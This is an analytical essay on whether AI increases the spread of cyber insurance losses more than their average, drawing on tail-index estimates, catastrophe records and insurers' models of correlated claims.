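# Does AI raise the variance of cyber losses rather than their average?

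## What is being claimed about AI and cyber losses?

Cyber losses are the costs that arise when computer systems fail, leak data or come under attack. Most are modest, such as a few days of lost trading after criminals lock a firm's files and demand a ransom, or an employee's payment of a forged invoice. A few are very large. NotPetya, a malicious program that spread by itself through company networks around the world in 2017, cost about $10 billion, according to a White House estimate. In *Rewriting History*, Johansmeyer (2026) judged that estimate the most credible available.

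Artificial intelligence is relevant to these losses because recent models can find weaknesses in software and write code that exploits them. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release for this reason. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser (quoted in Insurance Journal's *Mythos Myths*, 2026). Defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a study from the Bank for International Settlements and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

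One view is that AI mainly makes extreme cyber losses larger or more likely, while average losses stay roughly the same. This view combines partial statements by insurers, financial authorities and researchers on AI risk, some of whom would accept only half of it. Strictly read, it means that the true average loss stays the same and only the spread around it grows. A looser reading is that ordinary years stay much as they are but rare bad years get worse, which may raise the true average.

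### What counts as a cyber loss

A cyber loss need not come from an attack. According to Currat and colleagues, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, defines a cyber incident as an event that harms the security of a system or its information, "whether resulting from malicious activity or not". A faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike in 2024 therefore counts as one. Malicious events outnumber non-malicious ones by three to one in the claims behind Munich Re's *Cyber insurance* (2026), an annual survey by one of the largest reinsurers.

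Theft and fraud take money directly, often through business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a manager or supplier and persuade an employee to pay them. Extortion adds ransoms and the cost of responding to the demand. Business interruption is income lost while systems are down, and a firm that nobody attacked can lose income this way if its cloud provider fails. Recovery includes forensic work, notifying customers and restoring data. Liability includes damages for leaked personal records, legal defence and, where the law allows them to be insured, regulatory fines. Insurers classify liability as third-party cover and the victim's own costs as first-party cover. Munich Re puts the first-party share of its actively managed claims at 62%.

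Economic loss is the total cost to everyone affected, and insured loss is the part that insurers pay. Currat and colleagues cite an estimate that insurance covers only about 1% of the world's economic cyber losses. Many small firms buy no cyber insurance, and those that do may not be covered for a given loss. Fraud is a common example. If a criminal tricks an employee without breaking into any system, a crime policy may pay where a cyber policy would not.

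Estimates of the total economic cost differ by more than a factor of ten. Currat and colleagues found figures from about $1 trillion a year to above $10 trillion. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a March 2026 paper from the non-profit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives a lower figure of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That total consists of about $200 billion in direct losses to individuals, $200 billion in businesses' direct losses and response costs, and $100 billion in spending on defence. It excludes accidents, stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations.

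Insurance data provide a rough check on these numbers. Cyber insurers collected $15.3 billion in premiums worldwide in 2024. If they cover 1% of losses, a $500 billion total implies $5 billion in claims, which those premiums could cover. A $10 trillion total implies $100 billion in claims, more than six times the premiums collected. Either the highest loss estimates are too high or the 1% is, and that uncertainty carries over to any conclusion about the whole economy drawn from insurance data.

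### An insurer's ordinary year

The reinsurer Gen Re published a hypothetical example in August 2026 that illustrates these terms. An insurer holds 10,000 cyber policies sold to mid-sized firms. Each policy costs $15,000 a year, so the insurer collects $150 million in annual premium. About 2% of policyholders make a claim each year, and the average claim is $250,000. That average is realistic, since Currat and colleagues report that the insurer Coalition's ransomware claims averaged $269,000 in 2025.

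Frequency is the number of loss events in a period, here 200 a year. Severity is the size of one loss, given that it happens, here $250,000 on average. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss:

10,000 policies × 2% × $250,000 = $50 million a year.

Ordinary losses like these, which are mostly separate from one another, are called attritional losses. An insurer expects them every year and sets its prices to cover them. The loss ratio is claims as a percentage of the premium earned. For this book (the insurer's whole set of policies), it is $50 million over $150 million, or 33%. Each policy also has a limit, the most the insurer will pay on it, which Gen Re sets at $2 million. If every policyholder claimed the full limit in one year, the insurer would owe $20 billion, 400 times the expected loss. Insurers pass on part of such exposure by buying insurance of their own, called reinsurance.

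Expected loss is the probability-weighted average of all possible losses, including those that have never happened. The observed average is the average of the losses on record. Suppose that once in a hundred years, on average, a single event triggers the full $2 million payout on 1,000 of the policies. It would cost $2 billion, which adds $20 million a year to the expected loss and brings it to $70 million. An insurer with ten years of records has a 90% chance of never having seen the event, in which case its observed average would still be near $50 million.

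Variance measures how far results scatter around their average. Its square root, the standard deviation, expresses that scatter in dollars. If the 10,000 policyholders suffer losses independently and every claim costs $250,000, the standard deviation of the yearly total is only $3.5 million. An exceedance probability is the chance that losses pass a stated amount. Under these assumptions, the chance that yearly losses exceed $60 million is about one in 400.

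Real cyber insurance results are much less steady. *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026), from CyberCube, which builds risk models for insurers, gives a 25% chance that an insurer's loss ratio will come in ten points higher than the insurer expected, a 10% chance of twenty points and a low single-digit percent chance of thirty. In the Gen Re book, ten points would mean $15 million, or 60 extra claims. If claims were independent, the chance of that would be below one in 10,000.

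Much of the difference comes from conditions that change for many policyholders at once. In 2019, loss ratios across the US industry rose by an average of 30 points. CyberCube links the rise to a newly found weakness in Windows and the rapid spread of services that rent ransomware to other criminals. Ordinary claims became more common everywhere that year, so loss ratios could rise without any one catastrophe.

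Accumulation is the more direct form of this dependence, in which many policyholders suffer losses from one shared cause, such as a cloud outage or a flaw in software they all use. Three companies supply over 60% of the world's cloud infrastructure, according to Currat and colleagues, so shared causes are easy to find. Accumulation is the main source of an insurer's tail, meaning its rare, very large losses. A tail is heavy, rather than thin, if the chance of very large values falls more slowly than exponentially. Statisticians often summarise how fast it falls with one number, the tail index.

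### Four rival hypotheses

The first hypothesis holds that AI mainly widens the tail of cyber losses or increases the correlation between them. Its most prominent proponent is the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) describes cyber risk as "increasingly about correlated failures" in a financial system that runs on shared software and services. This supports the claim about tails and correlation but does not address whether the average stays flat. A fuller staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), locates the main danger in effects of scale across common technologies. It also predicts that AI will cause weaknesses to be found, and possibly exploited, more often, which fits poorly with an unchanged average.

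The second hypothesis is that AI mainly makes attacks more frequent. Munich Re expects that, in the near term, agentic AI (systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human input) will affect the frequency of attacks more than their severity. The cyber insurer Coalition similarly argues that AI enables many more people to produce a working attack, but improves what the most capable attackers can do by less than headlines suggest.

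A third possibility is that AI raises both average losses and the chance of extreme losses. Halstead and Righetti (2026) surveyed experts and forecasters for *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a GovAI study of self-spreading malicious programs. If AI put the most powerful exploits within reach of moderately skilled hackers, respondents' median estimates of total expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, and their median estimates of the chance of a $10 billion attack roughly tripled.

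The fourth hypothesis is that defence and recovery can absorb most of what AI changes. Writing about cyber catastrophe in general, Johansmeyer (2025) argues in *Putting the Cyber Threat in Perspective* that cyber damage, unlike hurricane damage, is reversible, and that this naturally limits losses. Jim Williamson, chief executive of the insurer and reinsurer Everest, made a sceptical case about AI itself in June 2026. According to Insurance Journal, he said that the industry is "in the same arms race we were before AI", with defenders having the advantage, and placed an AI-assisted takedown of Microsoft's Azure cloud far outside the plausible tail.

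Applied to the Gen Re book, the hypotheses make different predictions. The 3% claim rate in the table is an illustration, not a forecast.

| Main effect of AI | A normal year | A bad year | The long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider tail or more correlation | About 200 claims and $50 million, as now | Much costlier or more likely than now, as one cause reaches thousands of policyholders | Observed average flat until a large event strikes; expected loss flat on the strict reading, higher on the loose one |
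| Higher frequency | More claims: at a 3% rate, 300 claims and $75 million | Worse, roughly in step with the normal year | Higher, and visible in the record within a few years |
| Higher average and heavier tail | Somewhat worse, or as now if the added risk lies in rare worms | Costlier or more likely than now | Higher, with much of the increase coming from rare years |
| Little that defence and recovery cannot absorb | About as now | Within the range of past catastrophes | About as now |

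Claims records can test the frequency hypothesis sooner than the other three, but one year of records would not be enough. A rise in losses from $50 million to $75 million adds about 17 points to the loss ratio, and on CyberCube's figures a swing that large has a 10% to 25% chance of occurring in any year, even if AI has no effect. Several such years in a row would be much stronger evidence. A run of quiet years fits the other three hypotheses about equally well, because they differ only on events that may not occur for a decade or more and on the expected loss, which nobody can observe directly.

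The word "variance" needs care because more frequent attacks also raise it. At a 3% claim rate, with independent claims of equal size, the standard deviation of the yearly total grows from $3.5 million to about $4.3 million. But it falls from 7% of the average to less than 6%, because the average grows faster, so the insurer's results become easier to predict. The insurer could raise its prices by half and carry on. More correlation makes results harder to predict. The number of claims in a normal year may not change, but a price based on normal years no longer covers the losses in bad ones.

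## How extreme are the largest cyber losses?

How much a bad year can cost depends on how quickly the chance of a loss falls as the loss gets larger. Researchers measured this for cyber losses well before AI models could find and exploit software flaws on their own, so their results provide a baseline for judging AI's effect. Most found that the chance falls very slowly, which is called a heavy tail, but they disagree about whether it falls slowly enough to make the expected loss infinite.

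### The tail index

The largest losses of many kinds, including those from earthquakes and fires, roughly follow a power law. Above some threshold θ, the chance that a loss X exceeds an amount x is

P(X > x) = (θ/x)^α

where α is the tail index. If α is 1, one in ten of the losses above the threshold is more than ten times the threshold, and one in a hundred is more than a hundred times. If α is 2, the proportions are one in a hundred and one in ten thousand. A smaller α means a heavier tail.

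The tail index α also determines whether losses have a finite mean and variance. Losses ten times as large are 10^α times less likely. When α is above 1, probability falls faster than size grows, so each tenfold range of losses adds less to the expected loss than the range below it, and the total is finite. When α is 1 or less, each range adds at least as much as the one below it, and the expected loss is infinite. The variance depends on squared losses, which grow a hundredfold when losses grow tenfold, so it is infinite when α is 2 or less.

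If the variance of cyber losses is already infinite, AI cannot raise it. The claim could still mean that AI lowers the tail index α, or raises the chance of a loss above a stated amount such as $10 billion.

To estimate α, an analyst first chooses a threshold u and discards every loss below it, because the power law usually describes only the largest losses. The most common method for the k losses that remain is the Hill estimator:

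α = k / [ln(X₁/u) + ln(X₂/u) + … + ln(Xₖ/u)]

Suppose the threshold is $1 million and three losses exceed it, at $2 million, $5 million and $20 million. The logarithms add up to 5.3, so the estimate is 3/5.3, or 0.57. If the largest loss had been $200 million, the estimate would have been 0.39.

The main alternative is to fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which losses exceed the threshold. For a loss above u, the chance that it exceeds u by more than y is

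(1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

where β sets the scale and ξ equals 1/α when the tail is heavy. Statisticians proved in the 1970s that this formula approximates the tails of a very wide class of distributions, provided the threshold is high enough.

Both methods are sensitive to the threshold. A high threshold leaves few losses, which makes the estimate less precise. The standard error of the Hill estimate is roughly α/√k, where k is the number of losses above the threshold, so with 25 losses it is about 20% of the estimate. A low threshold biases the estimate by including ordinary losses that do not follow the power law. Analysts therefore try many thresholds and look for a range over which the estimate is stable. In *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, Chen and Wang (2024) give a rule of thumb of keeping the largest 1% to 5% of losses.

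### Published estimates

The estimates with the heaviest tails come from databases of publicly reported losses. Eling and Wirfs (2019), in *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?*, extracted 1,579 cyber incidents from a database of operational losses (losses from failures of people, processes and systems or from outside events). They used a threshold to separate "cyber risks of daily life" from extreme ones. Eling and Schnell (2020), in *Capital Requirements for Cyber Risk and Cyber Risk Insurance*, fitted several distributions to past cyber losses to study how much capital insurers need. Chen and Wang report α estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 from the two studies, which imply an infinite mean. Such values are common for operational losses, and Chen and Wang also cite estimates of 0.7 to 1.2 for eight business lines in banking.

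Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, found even heavier tails. Their data came from Advisen, a US company that gathers incidents from news media, regulators and breach notices. Of its 132,126 events from 2008 to 2020, only 3,792 had both a loss amount and the victim details the analysis required. Most of their Hill estimates, calculated by business sector and by type of incident, were below 0.5, and they concluded that the mean was generally infinite whatever the sector. For malicious data breaches, the median loss was $530,000 and the observed average was $25 million.

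In *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2023), Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues tested how much their earlier result depended on method. They found that α varied significantly between estimators. It also changed when they trimmed the largest losses, which they did because very large reported figures are often unreliable and may never become actual costs. Depending on the method, the calculated price of insurance ranged from affordable to prohibitive.

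French police data have a lighter tail. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) uses complaints made from July 2015 to April 2019 to the Gendarmerie, which polices France outside the big cities. About 61,000 of the 208,000 complaints stated a financial loss. The median loss was €522 and the largest was just over €8 million. The researchers fitted one distribution to losses below about €10,000 and a generalised Pareto distribution to the 3.4% above that. They estimated α at 1.24, with a range of 1.21 to 1.26. This implies that the variance is infinite but the mean is finite, and they consider a finite mean necessary for a risk to be insurable.

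That narrow range understates the uncertainty. With the same threshold, the Hill estimator gives an α of about 1.04 with a 95% interval from 0.73 to 1.8, which does not rule out an infinite mean. Other ways of choosing the threshold give an α between 1.15 and 1.61. The preferred model also puts the value at risk (here, the loss that only 0.5% of complaints exceed) at 13 times the mean, but in the data it is 25 times the mean.

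Some research on data breaches suggests an even thinner tail. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and Heavy Tails*, found that the number of records exposed in US breaches followed a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. They also found that breaches had become neither larger nor more frequent over the previous decade. A lognormal tail is heavy, but it eventually falls faster than any power law, so the distribution's mean and variance are finite. Over the range of sizes in a typical dataset, a lognormal can be hard to tell apart from a power law. The number of exposed records is also an imperfect guide to cost, and Malavasi and colleagues say the link between them is still debated.

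The practical difference between the estimates is large. The percentages in this table follow from the power-law formula.

| Tail index α | Share of tail losses above 10 times the threshold | Share above 100 times | Mean | Variance | Where researchers find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 10% | Infinite | Infinite | Malavasi and colleagues, who mostly find this or lower |
| 0.65 | 22% | 5% | Infinite | Infinite | Eling and Wirfs; Eling and Schnell |
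| 1.24 | 6% | 0.3% | Finite | Infinite | Dacorogna and colleagues |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | Finite | Finite | Financial risks, for comparison |

### Why the estimates differ

One likely reason is that large losses are harder to hide. In a survey of cybersecurity leaders in the US, the UK and Ireland, 71% said they might not report a data breach. The survey is cited in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, a report by Pain and Romanosky (2026) for the Geneva Association, an insurers' group. According to *Modelling maximum cyber incident losses*, a study of German organisations, the public databases used in most earlier research are not guaranteed to be representative or complete.

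Suppose that, throughout the tail, a loss ten times as large is four times as likely to become public. The estimated α would then be about 0.6 too low, so a true value of 1.25, close to the French result, would appear as 0.65, close to that of Eling and Wirfs. Selective reporting this strong could therefore explain the whole gap between the two estimates, but nobody has measured how strong it is.

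Most complaints in the French data came from individuals, and fraud accounted for 87% of the losses above €500, so the results may not apply to large companies. Recording errors can also distort estimates of the largest losses. Dacorogna and colleagues checked the 1,100 largest entries by hand, and the most common mistake was a missing decimal point, which turned €500.00 into €50,000.

Definitions of cyber loss also vary. More than a third of the losses that Malavasi and colleagues analysed fall under unauthorised contact or disclosure, a category that includes companies using personal information to contact people without permission. These cases have little in common with ransomware or online fraud against individuals.

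Insurance claims data would avoid some of these problems, but policy limits cap the largest claims. Under the $2 million limit in Gen Re's example, a $3 million loss and a $300 million loss would both appear as $2 million. An analyst who ignored the limit would estimate a much thinner tail than that of the victims' actual losses.

A more basic objection is that no real loss can exceed the world's total wealth, so no real mean is infinite. Chen and Wang accept this but argue that infinite-mean models often fit the available data better, and that imposing a maximum can give varying or misleading results. For losses above $1 million with an α of 0.65, the mean is about $30 million if the largest possible loss is $1 billion, and about $159 million if it is $100 billion. The mean is finite but depends mostly on a maximum that nobody knows. With an α of 1.24, the same increase in the maximum raises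 the mean only from $4.4 million to $4.9 million.

### How losses have changed since 2008

Losses to individual organisations were growing long before AI could have contributed much. Pain and Romanosky report figures from the research firm Cyentia showing that the median loss rose about 15-fold in 15 years, from $190,000 to almost $3 million. The largest 10% of losses averaged more than $28 million in 2024, nearly five times the 2008 level.

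The largest losses grew far more than the median in dollars, but less in proportion. The average for the top 10% was about 30 times the median at the start of the period and about 10 times at the end, so the tail did not widen relative to ordinary losses.

A 15-fold rise in 15 years is about 20% a year, and most of that period came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If the median keeps growing at 20% a year, that alone will not be evidence that AI has had an effect. Pain and Romanosky point to other causes, including companies' growing reliance on outside suppliers. Break-ins through technology suppliers caused 23% of incidents in 2024, up from 11% in 2020.

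The trend in severity is uncertain. Pain and Romanosky describe the data on it as partial, and other sources differ. Malavasi and colleagues also found that the mean and median loss rose between 2008 and 2020, but they note that Eling and Wirfs had found both falling. In the French complaints, the frequency of losses above €10,000 showed no clear change between 2015 and 2019.

### The record of cyber catastrophes

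These datasets mostly record losses one organisation at a time. Johansmeyer, who used to run a service that estimates insurers' losses from disasters, has compiled a separate record of events that hit many organisations at once. It covers events since 1998 that cost at least $800 million, adjusted for inflation. It leaves out attacks on a single company, such as the $1.4 billion breach at the credit bureau Equifax.

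*Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes* (Johansmeyer, 2024) counted 21 such events over 25 years, with total losses of $310 billion, or about $12 billion a year. Nearly $120 billion of this came in 2003. In another article on the same data, Johansmeyer put the combined losses for 2003 and 2004 at $187 billion, or 60% of the total. The two costliest events, the computer worms SoBig and MyDoom, struck in those years.

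Natural disasters caused about $4.3 trillion in losses from 1998 to 2021, nearly 14 times the cyber total. The 2017 WannaCry ransomware reached around 150 countries and cost $4 billion, whereas Hurricane Ian struck mainly Florida and the Carolinas and cost around $100 billion.

Johansmeyer thinks the gap exists because cyber damage can be reversed. In 2015 a cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid left 230,000 people without electricity for up to six hours. When Hurricane Ida hit Louisiana in 2021, 1.1 million people lost power for more than a week. The storm destroyed more than 22,000 power poles and 5,261 transformers, which crews had to replace on site. Recovery from a cyberattack usually takes less time, labour and equipment, which he thinks caps the cost. He therefore finds it hard to believe a scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's of London in which one cyberattack costs the world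 $3.5 trillion over five years. That would be more than ten times the cost of all the catastrophes he had counted.

Four more events followed between May 2023 and the summer of 2024: the theft of data through the file-transfer program MOVEit, attacks on the payment processor Change Healthcare and the car-dealership software company CDK, and the faulty CrowdStrike update. Johansmeyer's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* puts their combined cost at $5.7 billion, but also gives a range of $8 billion to $10 billion. He concluded that catastrophes were becoming more frequent but smaller, and that the economic threat remained manageable.

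Johansmeyer's latest list, from 2026, contains 24 events with total losses of about $356 billion in 2025 dollars, only slightly more than natural disasters cost in 2024 alone. He found that 82% of the losses came from 1998 to 2004 and that no event since 2009 had reached the list's average of $14.8 billion. The four events in 2023–2024 matched the 1998–2004 rate of two a year, but the average cost fell from about $21 billion to $1.3 billion.

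### Can 24 events bound the tail?

The decline in very costly events is too large to be luck. Nine events on the list cost more than the average, and all nine occurred in the first 11 of the 27 years. If such events had been equally likely throughout, the chance of all nine falling in those years would be about one in 3,000. Either the danger fell or people changed how they estimated losses.

Changes in estimation may explain part of the apparent fall in costs. Johansmeyer used estimates from one firm, mi2g, to guide his choice of figures for the three costliest events, which make up just over half of all losses on the list. Critics at the time accused mi2g of "spreading fear, uncertainty and doubt". Published figures for MyDoom ranged from $4 billion to $38.5 billion, and he chose $38 billion. Figures for the recent events come from other sources, such as the risk-modelling firm Cyence.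 Johansmeyer acknowledges these problems and replies that if the old figures are exaggerated, cyber catastrophes were even smaller than he says. That would support his view of past costs, but it would also weaken the evidence that costs have fallen.

Even if the decline is real, it is weak evidence about rare events. Sixteen years without an above-average catastrophe are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with an annual chance of one as high as 17%. A once-a-century event would have a 76% chance of not occurring in the full 27 years.

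The list is also too short to determine α. The Hill estimator gives about 0.5 when applied to all 24 events with the $800 million threshold. It gives about 1.3, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.4 to 2.1, when applied to the nine largest with the tenth as the threshold. Extrapolated to an event of $730 billion, ten times the largest on record, the first fit implies one about every 30 years and the second implies one about every 500 years. Both figures assume that the average frequency since 1998 still applies, which would be too pessimistic if the decline is real.

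The comparison with natural disasters does not settle the question either, because cyber catastrophes could cost a fourteenth as much overall and still have a tail just as heavy. The heaviness of the tail depends on α, which measures how quickly the chance of a loss falls as its size increases. Dacorogna and colleagues give typical α values of 1.2 to 2 for windstorms and floods and about 1 for earthquakes.

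Reversibility is a better reason to expect a limit, because it does not depend on a short list of past events. It applies mainly to the cost of interrupted business, since restoring a computer does not recover stolen money or make leaked records private again. Johansmeyer writes that the cost of a cyberattack depends largely on how long systems are unavailable. The limit therefore holds only while victims can recover quickly, even when many need the same specialists and suppliers at once.

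## Can extreme losses grow while the average stays the same?

Extreme losses can grow without raising the expected loss, but only if other losses fall enough to offset the increase. How far they must fall depends on what makes losses more extreme. Gen Re's book of 10,000 policies provides a way to compare these causes in dollars. The starting point is 200 claims and an expected loss of $50 million a year, with a standard deviation of $3.5 million if claims are independent.

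### Measuring spread and extremes

*Increasing Risk* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1970) defines a mean-preserving spread as a change that moves probability from the middle of a distribution towards both ends without changing the mean. An insurer's losses change in this way if they go from $50 million every year to $40 million in half of all years and $60 million in the other half.

Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that this is equivalent to adding random noise that averages zero whatever the original outcome. It is also equivalent to a change that every risk-averse person would dislike or, at best, not mind. To test for it, let F(x) be the chance that the loss is x or less before the change, and G(x) the same chance afterwards. The change is a mean-preserving spread if

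∫₀^y [G(x) − F(x)] dx ≥ 0 for every y,

with equality when y is the largest possible loss. In insurance terms, the expected loss stays the same, while the expected cost of covering everything above a chosen amount never falls, whatever the amount.

When two loss distributions have the same average, the one with the larger variance does not always have larger expected losses above a given threshold. Suppose one insurer loses $40 million in 99 years out of 100 and $1.04 billion in the remaining year, while a second has an equal chance each year of losing nothing or $100 million. Both have an expected annual loss of $50 million, and the first has about twice the standard deviation. But a reinsurer that covered everything above $40 million would expect to pay $10 million a year to the first insurer and $30 million to the second. Neither distribution is a mean-preserving spread of the other, so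 risk-averse people could reasonably disagree about which is worse.

Insurers and their regulators often look directly at the tail instead. Value at risk (VaR) is the annual loss that only a small, stated share of years exceed. For Gen Re's book, the 99.5% VaR is about $59 million, so losses exceed that amount in one year out of 200. Tail value at risk (TVaR) is the average loss in those worst years, here about $60 million. The two are close because independent claims of equal size have a thin tail.

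### A rare shared event

Suppose AI helps defenders prevent one ordinary claim in five, but also creates a 1% chance each year of an attack that costs 4,000 policyholders $250,000 each. Ordinary claims fall from 200 to 160 a year, which saves $10 million. The attack would cost $1 billion, so a 1% chance of it adds $10 million to the expected annual loss. The expected loss is still $50 million, but the standard deviation rises from $3.5 million to about $100 million.

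In 99 years out of 100, the insurer pays about $40 million and its loss ratio is 27% instead of 33%. An observer who saw only those years would conclude that AI had reduced cyber risk. In the remaining year, the insurer pays about $1.04 billion, almost seven times its premium income.

VaR can fall even when extreme losses grow. The 95% VaR falls from $56 million to $46 million, because the attack happens less often than one year in 20, while the 99.5% VaR rises from $59 million to $1.04 billion. The 99.5% VaR would also exclude a still rarer attack. A 0.4% annual chance of an attack that hits all 10,000 policyholders and costs $2.5 billion also adds $10 million a year to the expected loss. The 99.5% VaR would then fall to about $50 million, but TVaR at the same level would rise to about $2 billion, because it averages the losses beyond the cut-off.

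Lopez and Nkameni (2026) use a similar division to model cloud outages in *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*. In their ordinary regime, outages affect policyholders separately and vary in length. In their stressed regime, one provider fails and all its customers lose service for the same length of time, so the sizes of their losses move together as well. Suppose each of the 4,000 victims is equally likely to lose $100,000 or $400,000. If their losses vary independently, the total will be very close to $1 billion. If all the losses depend on the length of one outage, the total will be either $400 million or $1.6 billion, but the expected total will still be $1 billion.

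Lopez and Nkameni recommend balancing a portfolio across cloud providers. If four providers each served 1,000 of the 4,000 exposed policyholders, and each had an independent 1% chance of failure, the expected loss would stay the same but the standard deviation would halve to about $50 million. The chance of at least one failure in a year would rise to almost 4%.

### More correlation between policyholders

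A shared event is an extreme form of correlation, and much weaker forms also matter. If N policyholders each have a probability p of making a claim, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the number of claims is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With 10,000 policies and a 2% claim rate, raising the correlation ρ from 0 to 0.01 lifts the standard deviation from 14 claims to about 141, or from $3.5 million to about $35 million. The mean stays at 200 claims. This weak correlation has a large effect because 10,000 policyholders form about 50 million pairs, and each pair adds a little to the variance. Even a correlation of 0.0001 doubles the variance.

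Selling more policies does little to steady an insurer's results when claims are correlated. If claims are independent, increasing the number of policies from 10,000 to 100,000 cuts the standard deviation from 7% of the mean to about 2%. With a correlation of 0.01, it stays at about 70%. *Index insurance under demand and solvency constraints* (2025) models accumulation as an extra heavy-tailed loss that grows in proportion to the number of policyholders. In that model, an insurer needs more policyholders before pooling makes its results steady enough.

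The formula holds the average constant by keeping p fixed. In practice, this means claims that would have come separately now come together, for example because criminals attack many firms through one shared flaw instead of a different flaw in each. If criminals add shared attacks to the existing ones, p and the expected loss both rise.

The correlation is also a poor guide to how bad the worst years are. A correlation of 0.01 could come from a claim rate that drifts from year to year around 2%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. If the rate follows a beta distribution, a common choice for uncertain proportions, the 99.5% VaR is about $185 million. The same correlation could come from a 1% yearly chance of an attack that hits about 1,400 policyholders, on top of 186 ordinary claims a year. The mean and variance are the same, but the 99.5% VaR is about $400 million.

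Insurers have worried about correlated losses for at least two decades. In *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, Bohme and Kataria (2006) noted that worms and viruses could make many systems fail together, which was often cited as an obstacle to cyber insurance. They added that the degree of correlation varies among other kinds of cyber risk.

Correlation is also easy to miss in claims records. Zeller and Scherer (2024), in *Is accumulation risk in cyber methodically underestimated?*, modelled ten companies with a combined average of 55 incidents a year, most of them from events that hit several companies at once. The 99.5% VaR is 113 incidents. An insurer that records every incident but treats them as independent would calculate a VaR of 76. If it had a 50% chance of linking each incident to its shared cause, it would calculate 90.

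All three versions have the same expected number of incidents for each company, so the insurer still prices each policy correctly. It would not see the mistake in its average profits until a very bad year. Some shared causes are easy to identify, such as the Microsoft Exchange flaws that attackers exploited in early 2021 amid heavy news coverage. Zeller and Scherer expect flaws like those found later that year in the Windows print service to be harder to trace, because the damage may appear later and in a different system.

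### An uncertain claim rate

Correlation can also arise without any single shared event. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) describes models with common risk factors, which are random conditions that affect all policyholders, such as changes in attackers' methods or in security practices. Suppose the number of claims N follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, but its average rate Λ varies from year to year. Then

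Var(N) = E[Λ] + Var(Λ).

If the claim rate is 200 every year, the standard deviation of the number of claims is about 14. If the rate varies from year to year, with a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 60 (30% of the mean), the standard deviation of the number of claims rises to about 62, or $15 million in losses. The expected loss does not change, because the average rate is still 200.

Cyber insurance results already seem to vary more than this. If the claim rate caused all the variation in Gen Re's book and the results followed a bell curve, a standard deviation of about 45% of the mean claim rate would roughly reproduce CyberCube's chances of unexpectedly high loss ratios. So AI would have to add a lot of variation before anyone could detect it in a few years of results.

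The claim rate can also be uncertain because nobody yet knows the effect of a lasting change. Suppose nobody knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more, and the claim rate is equally likely to settle at 100 or 300. The forecast then has a mean of 200 claims and a standard deviation of about 101. Once the rate has settled, yearly results could be about as steady as before, and a few years of claims would show which side had gained. AI would then have made losses harder to forecast now, but not permanently more volatile.

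### A heavier severity tail

A heavier tail in the size of individual losses is harder to reconcile with an unchanged average. If losses follow a power law from a minimum x_m upwards, called a Pareto distribution, and α is above 1, the mean is

αx_m / (α − 1).

Lowering α from 1.6 to 1.3 raises the mean from 2.67 to 4.33 times x_m. The loss that only one claim in 1,000 exceeds rises from about 75 to about 203 times x_m. The average claim beyond that point (the TVaR) rises from 200 to 880 times x_m.

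In Gen Re's example, x_m must be $93,750 for the average claim to be $250,000 with an α of 1.6. If α falls to 1.3 with x_m unchanged, the average claim rises to about $406,000. The number of claims would then have to fall by about 38%, from 200 a year to 123, to keep the expected annual loss at $50 million. Even with fewer claims, and assuming no policy limits, a claim above $10 million would occur about once every three and a half years instead of once every nine.

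A heavier severity tail raises the expected loss unless claim frequency falls enough to offset it. That fall would need a separate cause, such as better defence against ordinary attacks. The result still fits the looser reading that typical losses change little while extreme losses grow. The median claim rises by only 11%, from about $145,000 to $160,000, while the mean rises by 63%.

Policy limits would hide much of this from insurers. With Gen Re's limit of $2 million, the average payment rises by only 25%, from about $225,000 to $281,000, and the victims bear the rest of the increase.

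The table compares the changes. Its last row ignores policy limits.

| Change | Expected loss | Standard deviation | 99.5% VaR | What keeps the expected loss constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | $3.5 million | $59 million | – |
| 1% chance of a $1 billion shared event | $50 million | $100 million | $1.04 billion | 20% fewer ordinary claims |
| Correlation of 0.01 | $50 million | $35 million | $185 million or $400 million, depending on the cause | Separate claims become simultaneous |
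| Claim rate that varies by 30% | $50 million | $15 million | About $100 million | Good years balance bad ones |
| α falls from 1.6 to 1.3 | $50 million | Infinite before and after | Roughly $120 million before, $270 million after | 38% fewer claims |

Some published estimates suggest that α is 1 or less for cyber losses. If so, the expected loss is infinite, and the strict claim that extreme losses grow while the average stays the same has no meaning. Cutting the number of claims by 38%, or even 99%, would still leave the expected loss infinite. Chen and Wang point out that VaR remains finite in this case, while TVaR can be infinite.

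### Why observed averages and variances mislead

When losses are heavy-tailed, a single loss can dominate the average. The data Peters and colleagues used include 668 losses in the information sector, with a median of about $38,000 and an average of $12 million. The largest loss, $5 billion, makes up 62% of the total. Without it, the average would be less than $5 million.

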